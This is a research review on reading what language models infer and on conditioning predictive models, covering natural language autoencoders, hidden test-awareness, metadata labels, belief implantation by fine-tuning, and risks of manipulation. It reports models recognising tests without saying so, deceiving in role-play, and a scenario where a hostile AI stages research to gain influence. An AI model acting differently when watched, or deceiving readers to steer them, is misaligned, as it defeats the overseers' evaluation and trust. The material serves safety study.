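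A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations without needing a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training the two together rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

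Such descriptions can reveal what a model has inferred about the person who wrote a text. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, well before it wrote any Russian, the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers later found training examples that probably explain this, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

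Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on three facts about a text's origin: a blogger's age group, the period when an author wrote a book, and an essay writer's native language. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small chat model, for each fact in 32 wordings. With almost every wording, it answered more accurately from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text. The model apparently had information about the source that it couldn't or didn't report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the advantage may disappear in more capable models.

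The descriptions also include made-up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. Longer training doesn't necessarily help. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period as they became better for rebuilding activations, perhaps because other information was more useful for rebuilding them.

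Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for cases where Opus 4.6 recognized a test without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any description suggested that the model thought it was in a test. More than 5% of responses were counted on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

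These rates are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't measure how strongly a model believes something. The choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary, and a larger number would give higher rates. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions showed recognition of the test less often than the model's own words did, apparently because the sampled tokens missed the short passages where the model mentioned a test.

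A description may also be accurate without explaining the output. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether three tools that read activations help predict which prompt edits will change a model's behavior. None improved on reading the transcript alone. For claims whose edits did change the behavior, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly named the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

### Changing the inferred variable

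Researchers can test whether an inference drives the output by altering it inside the model. Van Adrichem and colleagues changed OLMo 2 7B's verb tense by copying in a variable's value from another prompt. The method did not work with randomly chosen directions or in an untrained network, but it did work with values from numbers in sums, so a successful swap alone doesn't show what the variable means.

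The autoencoder lets researchers run a similar test by editing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number after a system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers took the description of one activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so what the model had inferred about the reward probably affected its choice.

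An intervention can also change the output without changing the model's belief. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for neurons (single units of a network) that behave differently when a model writes that it may be in a test. Such statements originally appeared in 12.6% to 51.8% of responses, depending on the model and the test. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual levels reduced that to at most 1.4%, while holding randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

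In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the intervention also reduced refusals of harmful requests. Refusals fell even in responses that never mentioned a test, from 56.5% to 46.4% when the researchers held 30,000 neurons, so stated suspicion of a test can't fully explain the drop. To find out what else contributed, they repeated the intervention while preserving the neurons' direct contribution to a direction associated with refusal. They estimate that this direct contribution accounts for about half of the drop, and the loss of statements about tests for only 4–10%. Unstated suspicion could account for at most the remaining 39–47%.

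A probe for unstated suspicion also gave lower scores after the intervention. The score, measured before the model began reasoning, fell by 1.98 when the intervention targeted the selected neurons and by 1.07 when it targeted the same number of random ones, so more than half of the fall might come from disturbing the network in general.

### A ladder from scarce chips to ancient Greece

Hubinger and colleagues ask how a model's predictions change as a condition becomes less likely. They suggest comparing three conditions: production of GPUs, the chips used for most AI, has gone down significantly; all AIs have spontaneously melted; and it is currently ancient Greece. Each, if true, would make it less likely that an AI wrote the text that follows. They don't specify an experiment, but one could work as follows.

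A base model receives the same opening each time: "Notes on a research group's day. [Condition.] The group spent the morning". A version with no condition provides the baseline. The researchers write each condition in ten ways and generate 50 continuations from each wording, for a total of 500 per rung. At each rung, they measure:

- the surprisal of the condition, given the words before it
- the shares of continuations that treat the condition as real, ignore it, read as fiction, or continue as a prompt
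- the probabilities of words that depend on a consequence the prompt doesn't mention, such as "a chatbot", "a librarian" or "a priest" after "To check a fact, they asked"
- the probability of an AI author, from a follow-up phrase, and of different dates and sites if the model has metadata tags
- the score on a probe that separates news from fiction, trained on texts with matching layouts

The researchers ask the follow-up questions in separate copies of the text, so the questions can't affect the continuations. They also ask them in the baseline, which shows how much the questions themselves shift the answers.

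Three controls help interpret the results. The first denies the condition, as in "Contrary to rumor, no AIs have melted." A model that only responds to associated words will write about melted machines anyway. The second replaces the condition with an ordinary sentence of similar surprisal, such as one with a long list of lottery numbers. If this also produces fiction, the model is reacting to improbable wording rather than an improbable world. The third labels the opening as a news report or a short story, which shows what the measurements look like when the source is known.

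| Hypothesis | GPU production has fallen | All AIs have melted | It is ancient Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model accepts every condition | Delays and older chips; AI author slightly less likely | Researchers work without AI; AI author very unlikely | No computers; AI author ruled out |
| The model infers the likeliest source | Mostly treated as real | Mostly fiction or a prompt; AI author may become *more* likely | Almost entirely fiction, an exercise or a prompt, with a modern date |
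| The model responds to associated words | Chips, even when the condition is denied | Heat and metal, even when denied | Temples and philosophers, even when denied |
| The model ignores the condition | Same as baseline | Same as baseline | Same as baseline |

The probability of an AI author is the most useful measurement for telling the first two hypotheses apart. If the model accepts every condition, this probability should fall at each rung. If it infers the most likely source, the probability may fall at the first rung and rise at the second, because prompts in the training data often come with an AI's reply. It would not rise if the model favored a human novelist as the source.

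Continuations alone can't distinguish these hypotheses at the last rung, because a novel set in ancient Greece wouldn't mention computers either. But we know that nobody in ancient Greece wrote these notes in modern English, so if a measurement indicates that the model has inferred a genuine ancient document, either the measurement or the model is badly wrong.

A share of 20% among 500 continuations has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The share may well vary by more than that across the ten wordings, so the researchers should check that a change between rungs appears in most of them. If the continuations switch from reports to fiction between the first two rungs, the researchers could add intermediate conditions, such as an earthquake in Taiwan that stops chip production, to find where the switch happens.

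Finally, they could intervene at the second rung by shifting the activations along the probe's direction from fiction towards news. If the model had inferred that the notes were fiction, the new continuations should describe the consequences of losing every AI, and an AI author should become less likely. If the continuations only lose their dialogue and sound more like a newspaper, the probe's direction probably tracks style.

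## Making an improbable condition believable

When a model has taken a page for fiction or a prompt, a researcher can change its estimate in two ways, according to Bayes' rule. The researcher can add evidence that would appear more often in the intended world than in the alternatives. Evidence that is equally likely under every explanation won't change the estimate, however impressive it looks to a person. The researcher can also raise the probability that the model gives the intended world before it reads the prompt.

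### Supporting documents and trusted sources

In the earlier example, the page with the headline about AI alignment had a 5.6% chance of being a true report. Suppose the researcher adds a label at the top with a newspaper's name and web address, and that such labels are 50 times as common in true reports as in fiction. A prompt writer can copy the label freely, so it is as common in prompts as in true reports. The last column shows a different label, which is only a hundredth as common in prompts as in true reports.

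| Source of the page | Headline alone | Label that prompts copy | Label that prompts rarely have |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-reporting source | 5.6% | 8.1% | 75% |
| Fiction | 31% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Prompt | 62.5% | 90.1% | 8.3% |
| Text from the future | 0.6% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

The copied label nearly eliminates fiction as an explanation, but most of the probability fiction loses goes to the prompt explanation, because prompts were already eleven times as likely as true reports and the label doesn't change that ratio. Even a label that ruled out fiction completely would only raise the probability of a true report to 8.2%.

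The label in the last column is hard to find because anything the researcher can put in a prompt, someone else could put there too. It has to be something that most prompt writers could not produce or would not bother to.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a prompt about an alignment textbook could also show the post on several days, none of them April 1, along with technical analyses by other people and news articles from reliable outlets. They expect that such additions can solve the problem of fiction, which is plausible because parodies seldom attract serious technical reviews.

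The same documents are much weaker evidence against the explanation that someone wrote the text as a prompt. If ten newspapers decided independently whether to carry a story, and each were three times as likely to carry it if it was true, ten reports would multiply the odds that it was true by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But one person can write all ten reports in a prompt, and will make them agree. Researchers have also published this technique, so a thorough set of documents might even be evidence that the text is a prompt.

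Hubinger and colleagues also mention cryptographically signed testimonials from alignment researchers. Like the factors of RSA-2048, such a signature is hard to forge but easy to check, so it would help only with a predictor powerful enough to check it. The researcher writing the prompt would need colleagues willing to sign a false statement, and once people were known to do that, their signatures would be weaker evidence.

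### Date and address labels in training

A novelist can print any date on a page but doesn't control the date label that a developer's software attaches when it collects the page. A novel from 2024 that is set in 2050 would be labeled 2024. A model trained on labeled documents therefore has a reason to treat a label of 2050 differently from a mention of 2050 in the text, and Hubinger and colleagues propose using such labels to get real forecasts.

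In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tested year labels on T5, a Google model that fills in blanks in a text. They trained one version on news sentences from 2010 to 2018, each with a label such as "year: 2014" in front, and another on the same sentences without labels. They then tested both on news from 2019 and 2020, giving the first version year labels that were not in this training data. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

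| Version of T5 | News from 2010–18 | News from 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 11.68 | 14.37 |
| With year labels | 11.33 | 13.58 |

The labels helped a little more with the later years than with the earlier ones. But on a separate set of questions about facts such as which team an athlete plays for, neither version of the model could predict the answers that changed after 2018. The labeled version was only better at keeping the answers that had stayed the same.

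The labeled model was also better at distinguishing answers that would last from those that might change. Dhingra and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly for 2018 and moved the year forward to 2029. One model received the year in a label and the other in the sentence ("In 2025, ..."). The labeled model's confidence fell faster for kinds of answers that had changed before. For facts that never change, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, its confidence stayed about the same until 2022, four years past the end of its data, and then fell. A label of 2050 would have been 32 years past the end of the data.

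Keskar and colleagues (2019) trained a model called CTRL on documents that began with "control codes", such as the website a text came from. Users could then choose a code to get text of that kind. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest, so that the model would also work without it. Their model with 1.6 billion parameters answered 60.9% of a set of commonsense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

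The address doesn't have to exist. Gao and colleagues made up an address for each of their tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com, and the average score of the model trained with labels rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The same addresses barely affected a model trained without labels (55.7 to 55.8). The gain is small and comes from a single training run, but if it is real, the model used an address that was probably not in its training data as a clue to the page's contents. This might encourage a researcher who wants text from a site that doesn't exist yet. It is weaker evidence that the model inferred a real page at that address, since the words "fact" and "quiz" could have raised the score by association.

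Most studies of such labels test something different, whether they make training more efficient. Gao and colleagues' model matched one trained on 50% more text. It did just as well when they replaced every address with a random string, so the gain comes from knowing which documents belong together, not what the addresses mean. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match one trained on 100 billion without them, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. Developers have adopted the practice. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before every training example.

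Labels may also make a model worse at working out the source from the text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on strings from 32 artificial grammars. For some networks, about half of the training examples had labels that narrowed down the grammar. The researchers then gave each network the first few symbols of an unlabeled string and checked whether it could finish the string grammatically.

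| Labels in training | After 5 symbols | After 10 symbols | After 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three of the five choices that define a grammar | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five choices | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Probing the networks' activations gave consistent results. After five symbols, the probe could identify the grammar from the network trained without labels but did no better than chance with the other two. When the researchers supplied the labels, the networks trained on them predicted much better than before. If language models behave similarly, training with labels makes them rely more on the label and less on a short prompt. That would help a researcher who supplies the label, but the model would do worse when given only a headline.

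The design of the labels also matters for measuring what a model has inferred. Gao et al. and Higuchi et al. trained their models to predict only the text after the labels, not the labels themselves, so the readout of addresses and dates described earlier would not work on these models.

### Keeping the labels honest

If a model learns that labels are sometimes false, it could again treat a text labeled 2050 as a present-day text with a false label. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend that developers commit to using only genuine labels in training and make this as obvious to the model as they can. Researchers could still use false labels in prompts, as long as the model has learned to predict only its training data and not whatever a user might type.

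Perfect labels in the training data would not be enough to lead a model to treat a future date as genuine. Suppose a model has trained on a billion labeled documents, none of which had a false date in the future. The rule used earlier for coins, which starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, still gives the next document about a one-in-a-billion chance of having such a label. If the model gives the same chance to a genuine document from 2050, then a document with that date is equally likely to be genuine or mislabeled. Neither kind appears in the training data, so the model can't tell from counts alone which is more likely. It would need some understanding of how the labels are made, which is why Hubinger and colleagues want the labels' accuracy to be obvious.

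Some documents have wrong dates, which may be how modern text got into talkie's training data. Published prompts with forged labels are another risk, because they may end up in the next model's training data. Developers can distinguish real labels from forged ones by marking the real ones with a special token that ordinary text can't contain.

### Training in order of time

A second way to make documents from after the training cutoff believable is to train the model on text in the order people wrote it. Each new document is then later than nearly everything before it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that predicting next month's news would then be the same kind of task the model had been trained on throughout. This would raise the model's prior for documents from after the cutoff, which is very low after ordinary shuffled training.

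Hubinger and colleagues also see a limitation in how far ahead the model learns to predict. If developers feed in twenty years of text month by month, the model makes 240 one-month steps into the future. If they feed it in year by year, the model makes only twenty one-year steps. In neither case does it have to predict a page from 25 years ahead. They think a model that is reliable over short intervals could be extended to longer ones by repetition, but they consider it less likely to make the longer jump directly.

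Models trained in this order may also forget what they learned earlier. When Dhingra and colleagues trained their unlabeled model further on a mixture of old news and news from 2019, it improved on 2019 and got worse on earlier years. The version with year labels lost very little as long as the new articles made up at most 60% of the mixture. Time-ordered training might therefore work better with date labels.

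### Removing contradictory data

Some conditions seem improbable to a model because its training data contradict them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest removing the contradictory documents before training. To make a nuclear war in 2020 plausible to a model, for example, developers could leave out everything written after the war's supposed start. For the alignment headline, they could remove pages that reveal how far alignment research has progressed. If that multiplied the model's odds that research is far ahead by ten, the probability of the true report would rise from 5.6% to 37%, as in the earlier calculation.

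Hubinger and colleagues also require that the model not simply learn to predict the filter. If a collection has no pages on the state of alignment research, but thousands of pages that link to or argue with the missing ones, then somebody has obviously removed those pages. A model that inferred this would treat the headline as coming from a world like ours, in which the filter had happened to let a strange page through. Removing everything after a certain date leaves a less suspicious gap, because every collection ends somewhere. But it removes a lot of useful text and can help only with conditions about the time after that date.

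### Rejecting prompts that look artificial

Researchers could also write many versions of a prompt and let a second model, called a discriminator, reject the ones that look artificial. In effect, the discriminator estimates a likelihood ratio. If it learns from equal numbers of genuine pages and prompts and is perfectly accurate, its odds for a text are

P(text | genuine page) / P(text | prompt)

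In the headline example, the headline is 1,000 times as common in prompts as in true reports, so by itself it would score about 0.1%. But before the headline is taken into account, true-reporting sources are 90 times as common as prompts. A complete page that scored only 1.1% would therefore have even odds of being a true report rather than a prompt, and one that scored 50% would have odds of 90 to 1 in favor. Researchers who ignored this difference would discard prompts that the main model would have treated as true reports.

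As Hubinger and colleagues note, the method requires a discriminator that is at least as good as the main model at detecting prompts. If the main model detects a clue that the discriminator misses, the clue will be in every prompt that passes. Selection also can't supply information that is missing from every version. For example, a thousand versions of a page announcing the factors of RSA-2048 will all have the wrong factors or none. It is safer to leave such details out and choose a kind of document that rarely includes them, such as a short news item.

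Hubinger and colleagues describe another use for a discriminator, which avoids having to write the observation. One conditions on the discriminator reporting that a picture contains a dog, rather than showing the predictor a picture of a dog. With text, one could have a base model write pages from scratch and keep those that a classifier identifies as announcing a solution to alignment. No person would have invented the details, so the pages should contradict themselves less often. But the odds between sources stay the same. In the example, an exact predictor would write the headline on about one page in 62,500, and 5.6% of those pages would be true reports, the same share as when the researcher types in the headline.

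### Making tests look like real use

Researchers have tried combining rewriting with filtering on chat models that may suspect a test. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) starts with 371 role-playing scenarios, most of which tempt a character to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each in a more natural style, without headings or separate questions. The researchers then scored how closely each version resembled real use, using a probe from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They kept the highest-scoring version, or the original if no version scored higher.

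The average score rose by 30%. The share of prompts that the probe classified as real use rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, compared with 15.1% after random changes to the sentences. Even after the researchers had selected for this score, the probe classified nearly three-quarters of the prompts as tests.

Across the six chat models that answered both versions, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the rewritten prompts looking less like tests. They checked by hand that every rewrite kept the original intent.

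Their examples suggest a simpler explanation. One original prompt casts the model as an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame. The manager then asks what happened. Claude Opus 4.1 played the part and blamed a software problem. In the rewritten version, a user describes the same situation and asks what to tell the manager, and Claude recommended telling the truth. A model could well give both answers without inferring anything about whether it was in a test, because the first prompt calls for role-play and the second for advice.

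A better comparison would either keep the role-play and change only the style, or turn the role-play into a request for advice without making the style more natural. A rewrite lowers the apparent odds that a prompt is a test by removing features that are more common in tests than in real use, such as rigid formatting. It can't help when hardly any real user would set the task.

### Taking small steps

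In Jermyn's more cautious plan for using a predictor, the researcher would approach an improbable world gradually, starting with very mild conditions and moving forward about a month at a time. The researcher would look for a likely and entirely human path to a world that doesn't build advanced AI. For example, a religion that finds dignity only in human work might become prominent and turn people's efforts towards exploring space.

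Small steps do not make the destination any more probable. By the chain rule of probability,

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If each of three steps has a probability of 1/10 given the ones before it, the three together have a probability of 1/1,000, even if the researcher puts them all in the prompt at once. For an exact predictor, the order in which the prompt lists them doesn't matter either, as long as the events keep their dates.

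Writing out the steps can still help the researcher find a likelier path to the same kind of world. Another path might go through events with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Its probability would be 1/24, about forty times as high, but someone who described only the final world might never have thought of it.

After each step, the researcher can also sample continuations, sort them by the kind of world they imply, and drop an event if the share that reads as fiction jumps. If the model writes each month's news itself, working in steps also shortens the search. An event with a probability of 1/10 takes ten attempts to find on average, so finding three in a row takes about 30 attempts, compared with about 1,000 if the researcher starts from the beginning each time. The finished history is as improbable as before, but the model has written the details. However, a model that recognizes AI-written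 text may then infer an AI author.

Not every sequence of small steps has these advantages. Jermyn also considered asking for research from five years ahead, conditioning on that research existing today, and then asking for another five years. Each repetition moves five years of progress into the present at once, which is far less likely than an ordinary month's progress. Jermyn rejected the idea because a powerful AI would be the obvious explanation for such a jump.

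### Fine-tuning on invented documents

If a prompt can't provide enough evidence for an improbable condition, researchers can first train the model to assign that condition a higher probability. In synthetic document fine-tuning, which Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog described in April 2025, researchers write a description of a world in which some false claim is true. A language model turns the description into thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents. The researchers then train the target model to predict these documents, much as in pre-training.

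Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this with prompting and with directly editing a model's weights. Their main model was the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 24 false claims, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages and a marker in front of each invented document kept the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible and used the best one.

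Both prompting and fine-tuning led the model to use most of the claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for an oven. But when the researchers told the model to reason from first principles, or had another model argue against a claim, the prompted model often gave the claim up. The fine-tuned model usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. In tests with Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length, longer reasoning made little difference. A good prompt can therefore produce the right behavior without much lasting effect on what the model treats as true.

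Fine-tuning was less successful with claims that contradict basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues used four kinds of claim. They also trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate implanted false claims from true statements on topics it had not seen.

| Kind of claim | Example | Could the probe tell it from the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
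| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Not for three of the five claims |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly yes |
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Mostly yes |

The model trained on the gravity claim used the wrong law to solve physics problems, and its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars changed accordingly. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated this law and asked what was false, it could identify the error. It apparently had two accounts of gravity, and the question determined which one it used. One would expect this from Bayes' rule, because many thousands of physics texts in the original training data are still evidence against the invented ones. Writing the invented texts better may not overcome that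 evidence.

The probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe picked up on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the invented documents than in ordinary web pages. It may also have responded to a resemblance to hypothetical scenarios. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that fine-tuning doesn't avoid the basic problem of finding out what a model believes, since a fine-tuned model could also be playing a role.

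Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models fine-tuned on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as fictional companies. Some of this training's success may come from weakening the model's general ability to distinguish fact from fiction, which would be a poor way to get realistic predictions.

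Their own method needs only one round of training for any number of claims. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small chat model, on documents about roughly 10,000 false claims. Each document followed a tag that stated its claim. They also included documents with true claims in the tag, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. This resembles training with honest labels, except that the tag accurately describes the document that follows rather than the real world.

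Sutradhar and Roger then put new claims in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the rate was lower for false claims from two public datasets. When a user objected, the trained model also gave up a claim more easily than a model fine-tuned on that single claim.

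The method was weak on claims about events after the cutoff, which are the kind a forecast needs, although Slocum and colleagues had found such claims the easiest to implant. The model had no knowledge that contradicted the claims, but it also had none to connect them with, and it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

To test whether the model internally rejected the claims, the researchers decoded its activations into words and counted those related to falsehood, such as "wrong" and "mistaken". These words appeared often when the original model read a false claim in the tag, but after training they were about as rare as for true statements. Further training rewarded the model for acting on a claim without mentioning the tag. This raised the measured rate again, but the researchers acknowledge that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag.

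Sutradhar and Roger also tried using the tag to change whether a model thinks it is being tested. In these first experiments, the tag did not clearly work better than the same statement in an ordinary system prompt, partly because small models often already acted as if they believed the ordinary prompt. Larger models have firmer knowledge and are more likely to notice a conflict with it, but Sutradhar and Roger have not tested any with more than 27 billion parameters.

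## The tradeoff between a useful condition and a plausible one

Even if one of these methods works and the model accepts an improbable condition as a real observation, the researcher may not get what they wanted. A condition that specifies success covers every way the success could have happened or seemed to happen, including luck and exaggeration. The more impressive the success, the less likely it is to have come from ordinary good work.

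### Luck and the look of success

The two GPT-3.5 prompts about "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" illustrate a mild form of this loss. Adding "ARC Technical Report" to the title led the model to claim a full solution, but the excerpt only mentions "a set of principles and strategies" without describing any. Hubinger and colleagues also tried some of these prompts on the base model davinci. Its output was repetitive, but it also seemed to predict that a paper with this title would not contain a solution. If hardly any such paper contains a solution, then conditioning on a paper that claims one mostly selects for the claim rather than for an actual solution.

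Luck causes a similar loss even when the success is real. Suppose a model has trained on records of people choosing between a safe act that always pays 5 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise loses 15. A researcher who wants good decisions conditions on a payoff of 10. Only gamblers ever get 10, so a perfect predictor will always show someone gambling. But the average result of gambling is

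0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−15) = −12.5

The prediction is correct, since anyone who won 10 must have gambled. It is just terrible advice.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that trained models make this mistake. They studied models that choose actions by predicting what a player who achieved a given reward would have done. In their simplest game, one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. When players choose at random, a third of those who get 1 got it by gambling. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because records of losing gambles never match the condition.

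The paper's solution is to group the records by how the player behaved and condition on the group's average reward. This raised the best average score from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling game, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in a version of the number puzzle 2048. For a text predictor, a rough equivalent would be to ask for a plan that careful reviewers rated highly before it was tried, instead of one that turned out to work.

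The problem gets worse as the requested result becomes rarer. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved a limit on how far the average reward can fall short of the one requested:

shortfall ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here H is the number of decisions, each of which earns between 0 and 1, ε is the chance that an action doesn't have its usual result, and α is the share of records with the requested total. For a single decision with ε = 1%, the shortfall is at most 0.04 if half the records have the requested total. If only 1% have it, the limit is 1.02, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible reward is 1.

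A predictor can also be too cautious. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. A player who starts with a heart has an even chance of winning whatever they choose next, while one who starts with a diamond wins only by choosing two more. If the training data come from random players, a quarter of all games are wins that start with a heart, and an eighth are wins with three diamonds. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, as if a random player were going to make the remaining choices, although the model itself would always choose the other two diamonds. A model asked for a successful research plan might likewise avoid any plan that needs several good steps in a row.

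Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own games fixes this. In the card game, the odds of starting with a diamond double with each retraining, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and then 4/5. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that training a model on AI-written text makes it more likely to predict an AI author, which is a drawback for anyone who wants it to predict *human* work.

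Reviewers make mistakes, so asking for their approval instead of success leaves another problem. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a score as the sum of a true value and an error, and show that the average true value among very high scores depends on how often the error is extreme. Suppose the true value follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the error follows the same curve, papers that score 10 will have an average true value of 5. But if the error exceeds 10 one time in 100, nearly every paper that scores above 10 will have an ordinary true value and a huge error, because the chance of a true value above 10 is less than one in 10²³.

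They prove that with errors of the second kind, called heavy-tailed, the average true value falls back to what it would have been without selection as the required score rises. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the average keeps growing. The two reward models they tested, which score chatbots' answers, appeared to be light-tailed, but they think the independence assumption probably fails in practice. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises against optimizing too hard for a measurement with heavy-tailed error. An alignment paper's score could easily have such an error, since a paper that completely fools its reviewers can score as high as a correct one.

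### From rare outputs to dangerous ones

Accepting only a fraction q of outputs can raise the probability of a bad output from p to at most p/q. For example, if one output in a million is bad and we accept one in 1,000, at most one accepted output in 1,000 is bad. This limit is the basis of the safety guarantee for quantilizers, which are systems that draw at random from the best fraction q of a trusted distribution.

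RyanCarey (2021) pointed out in *RyanCarey's Shortform* that the guarantee is very weak for a prompted language model, because q is then the probability that a human would write the prompt. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that as q shrinks, a request for a capable biologist might first produce someone who could plausibly exist, then the same person having the best insight of their life, and eventually a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. The post concludes that quantilizing makes a generative model more dangerous to the extent that it makes the model more powerful. A commenter thought this statistical tradeoff mattered less than whether the training distribution was safe.

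*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* considers the case where a hostile AI is the source of the bad output. In its example, a model has to account for humanity suddenly getting organized and doing a thousand years of excellent alignment research. One explanation is that an AI had secretly taken over and staged the research, which would take it little effort. The AI would do this because people in another world might ask a predictor for this kind of research and then build what the research describes, giving the AI influence in a world where it had never existed.

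Hubinger and colleagues argue that a predictor could imitate a hostile AI even if no such AI exists and the training data contains no examples of one. The predictor only has to be able to represent the possibility that such an AI exists and would try to deceive its readers. It doesn't have to be superintelligent either. They compare it to a human researcher doing their best to act as a hostile superintelligence would, and it would be unwise to follow that researcher's advice.

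Let n be the probability that the model gives, before any condition, to a world without a manipulating AI. Let c be the probability of the condition in such a world. The post assumes that a manipulating AI would always bring about whatever the researchers condition on, so in a manipulated world the condition has a probability of 1. By Bayes' rule,

P(no manipulation | condition) = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

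| Prior for a world without manipulation (n) | c = 0.1 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The chance of an unmanipulated sample falls to about half when the condition is as improbable as a manipulating AI was to begin with. This is also the worst case the quantilizer's limit allows. The chance of manipulation rises by the full factor of one over the condition's probability because the manipulating AI always meets the condition.

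### When to use the predictor and when to act

Whether a 50% chance of manipulation is acceptable depends on the alternative. The post assumes that an unmanipulated sample solves the problem and a manipulated one is fatal. Let s be the chance of success by some other means. The odds that a sample is unmanipulated are nc to 1 − n, so using the predictor is better only if these odds are higher than s to 1 − s:

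c > (1 − n)/n × s/(1 − s)

This is a lower limit on how improbable a condition can reasonably be. With n = 0.99, the limit is about 0.1% for people who otherwise have a 10% chance of success, 1% for those with a 50% chance, and 9% for those with a 90% chance. The post advises staying well above the limit, because working near it would require extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

Often the alternative is to carry out the plan in reality instead of conditioning on its success. The chance of success is then c itself. Putting c in place of s and dividing both sides by c gives

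1 − c > (1 − n)/n, or c < 2 − 1/n

With n = 0.99, the predictor is better for any plan with less than about a 99% chance of working. With n = 0.6, that threshold drops to 33%. If n is 0.5 or less, acting is always better.

The formula can recommend alarming choices. With n = 0.99 and a plan that has one chance in 1,000 of success, it favors the predictor, although 91% of the samples would be manipulated. It does so because a 9% chance of success is better than 0.1%, and because it treats a failed plan as final as a manipulated sample. If people could try something else with a 50% chance of success, the floor of 1% would rule this condition out. The break-even formula therefore applies only when there is no third option. Researchers also can't learn from a manipulated sample as they could from a failed plan, because they would not know that it was manipulated.

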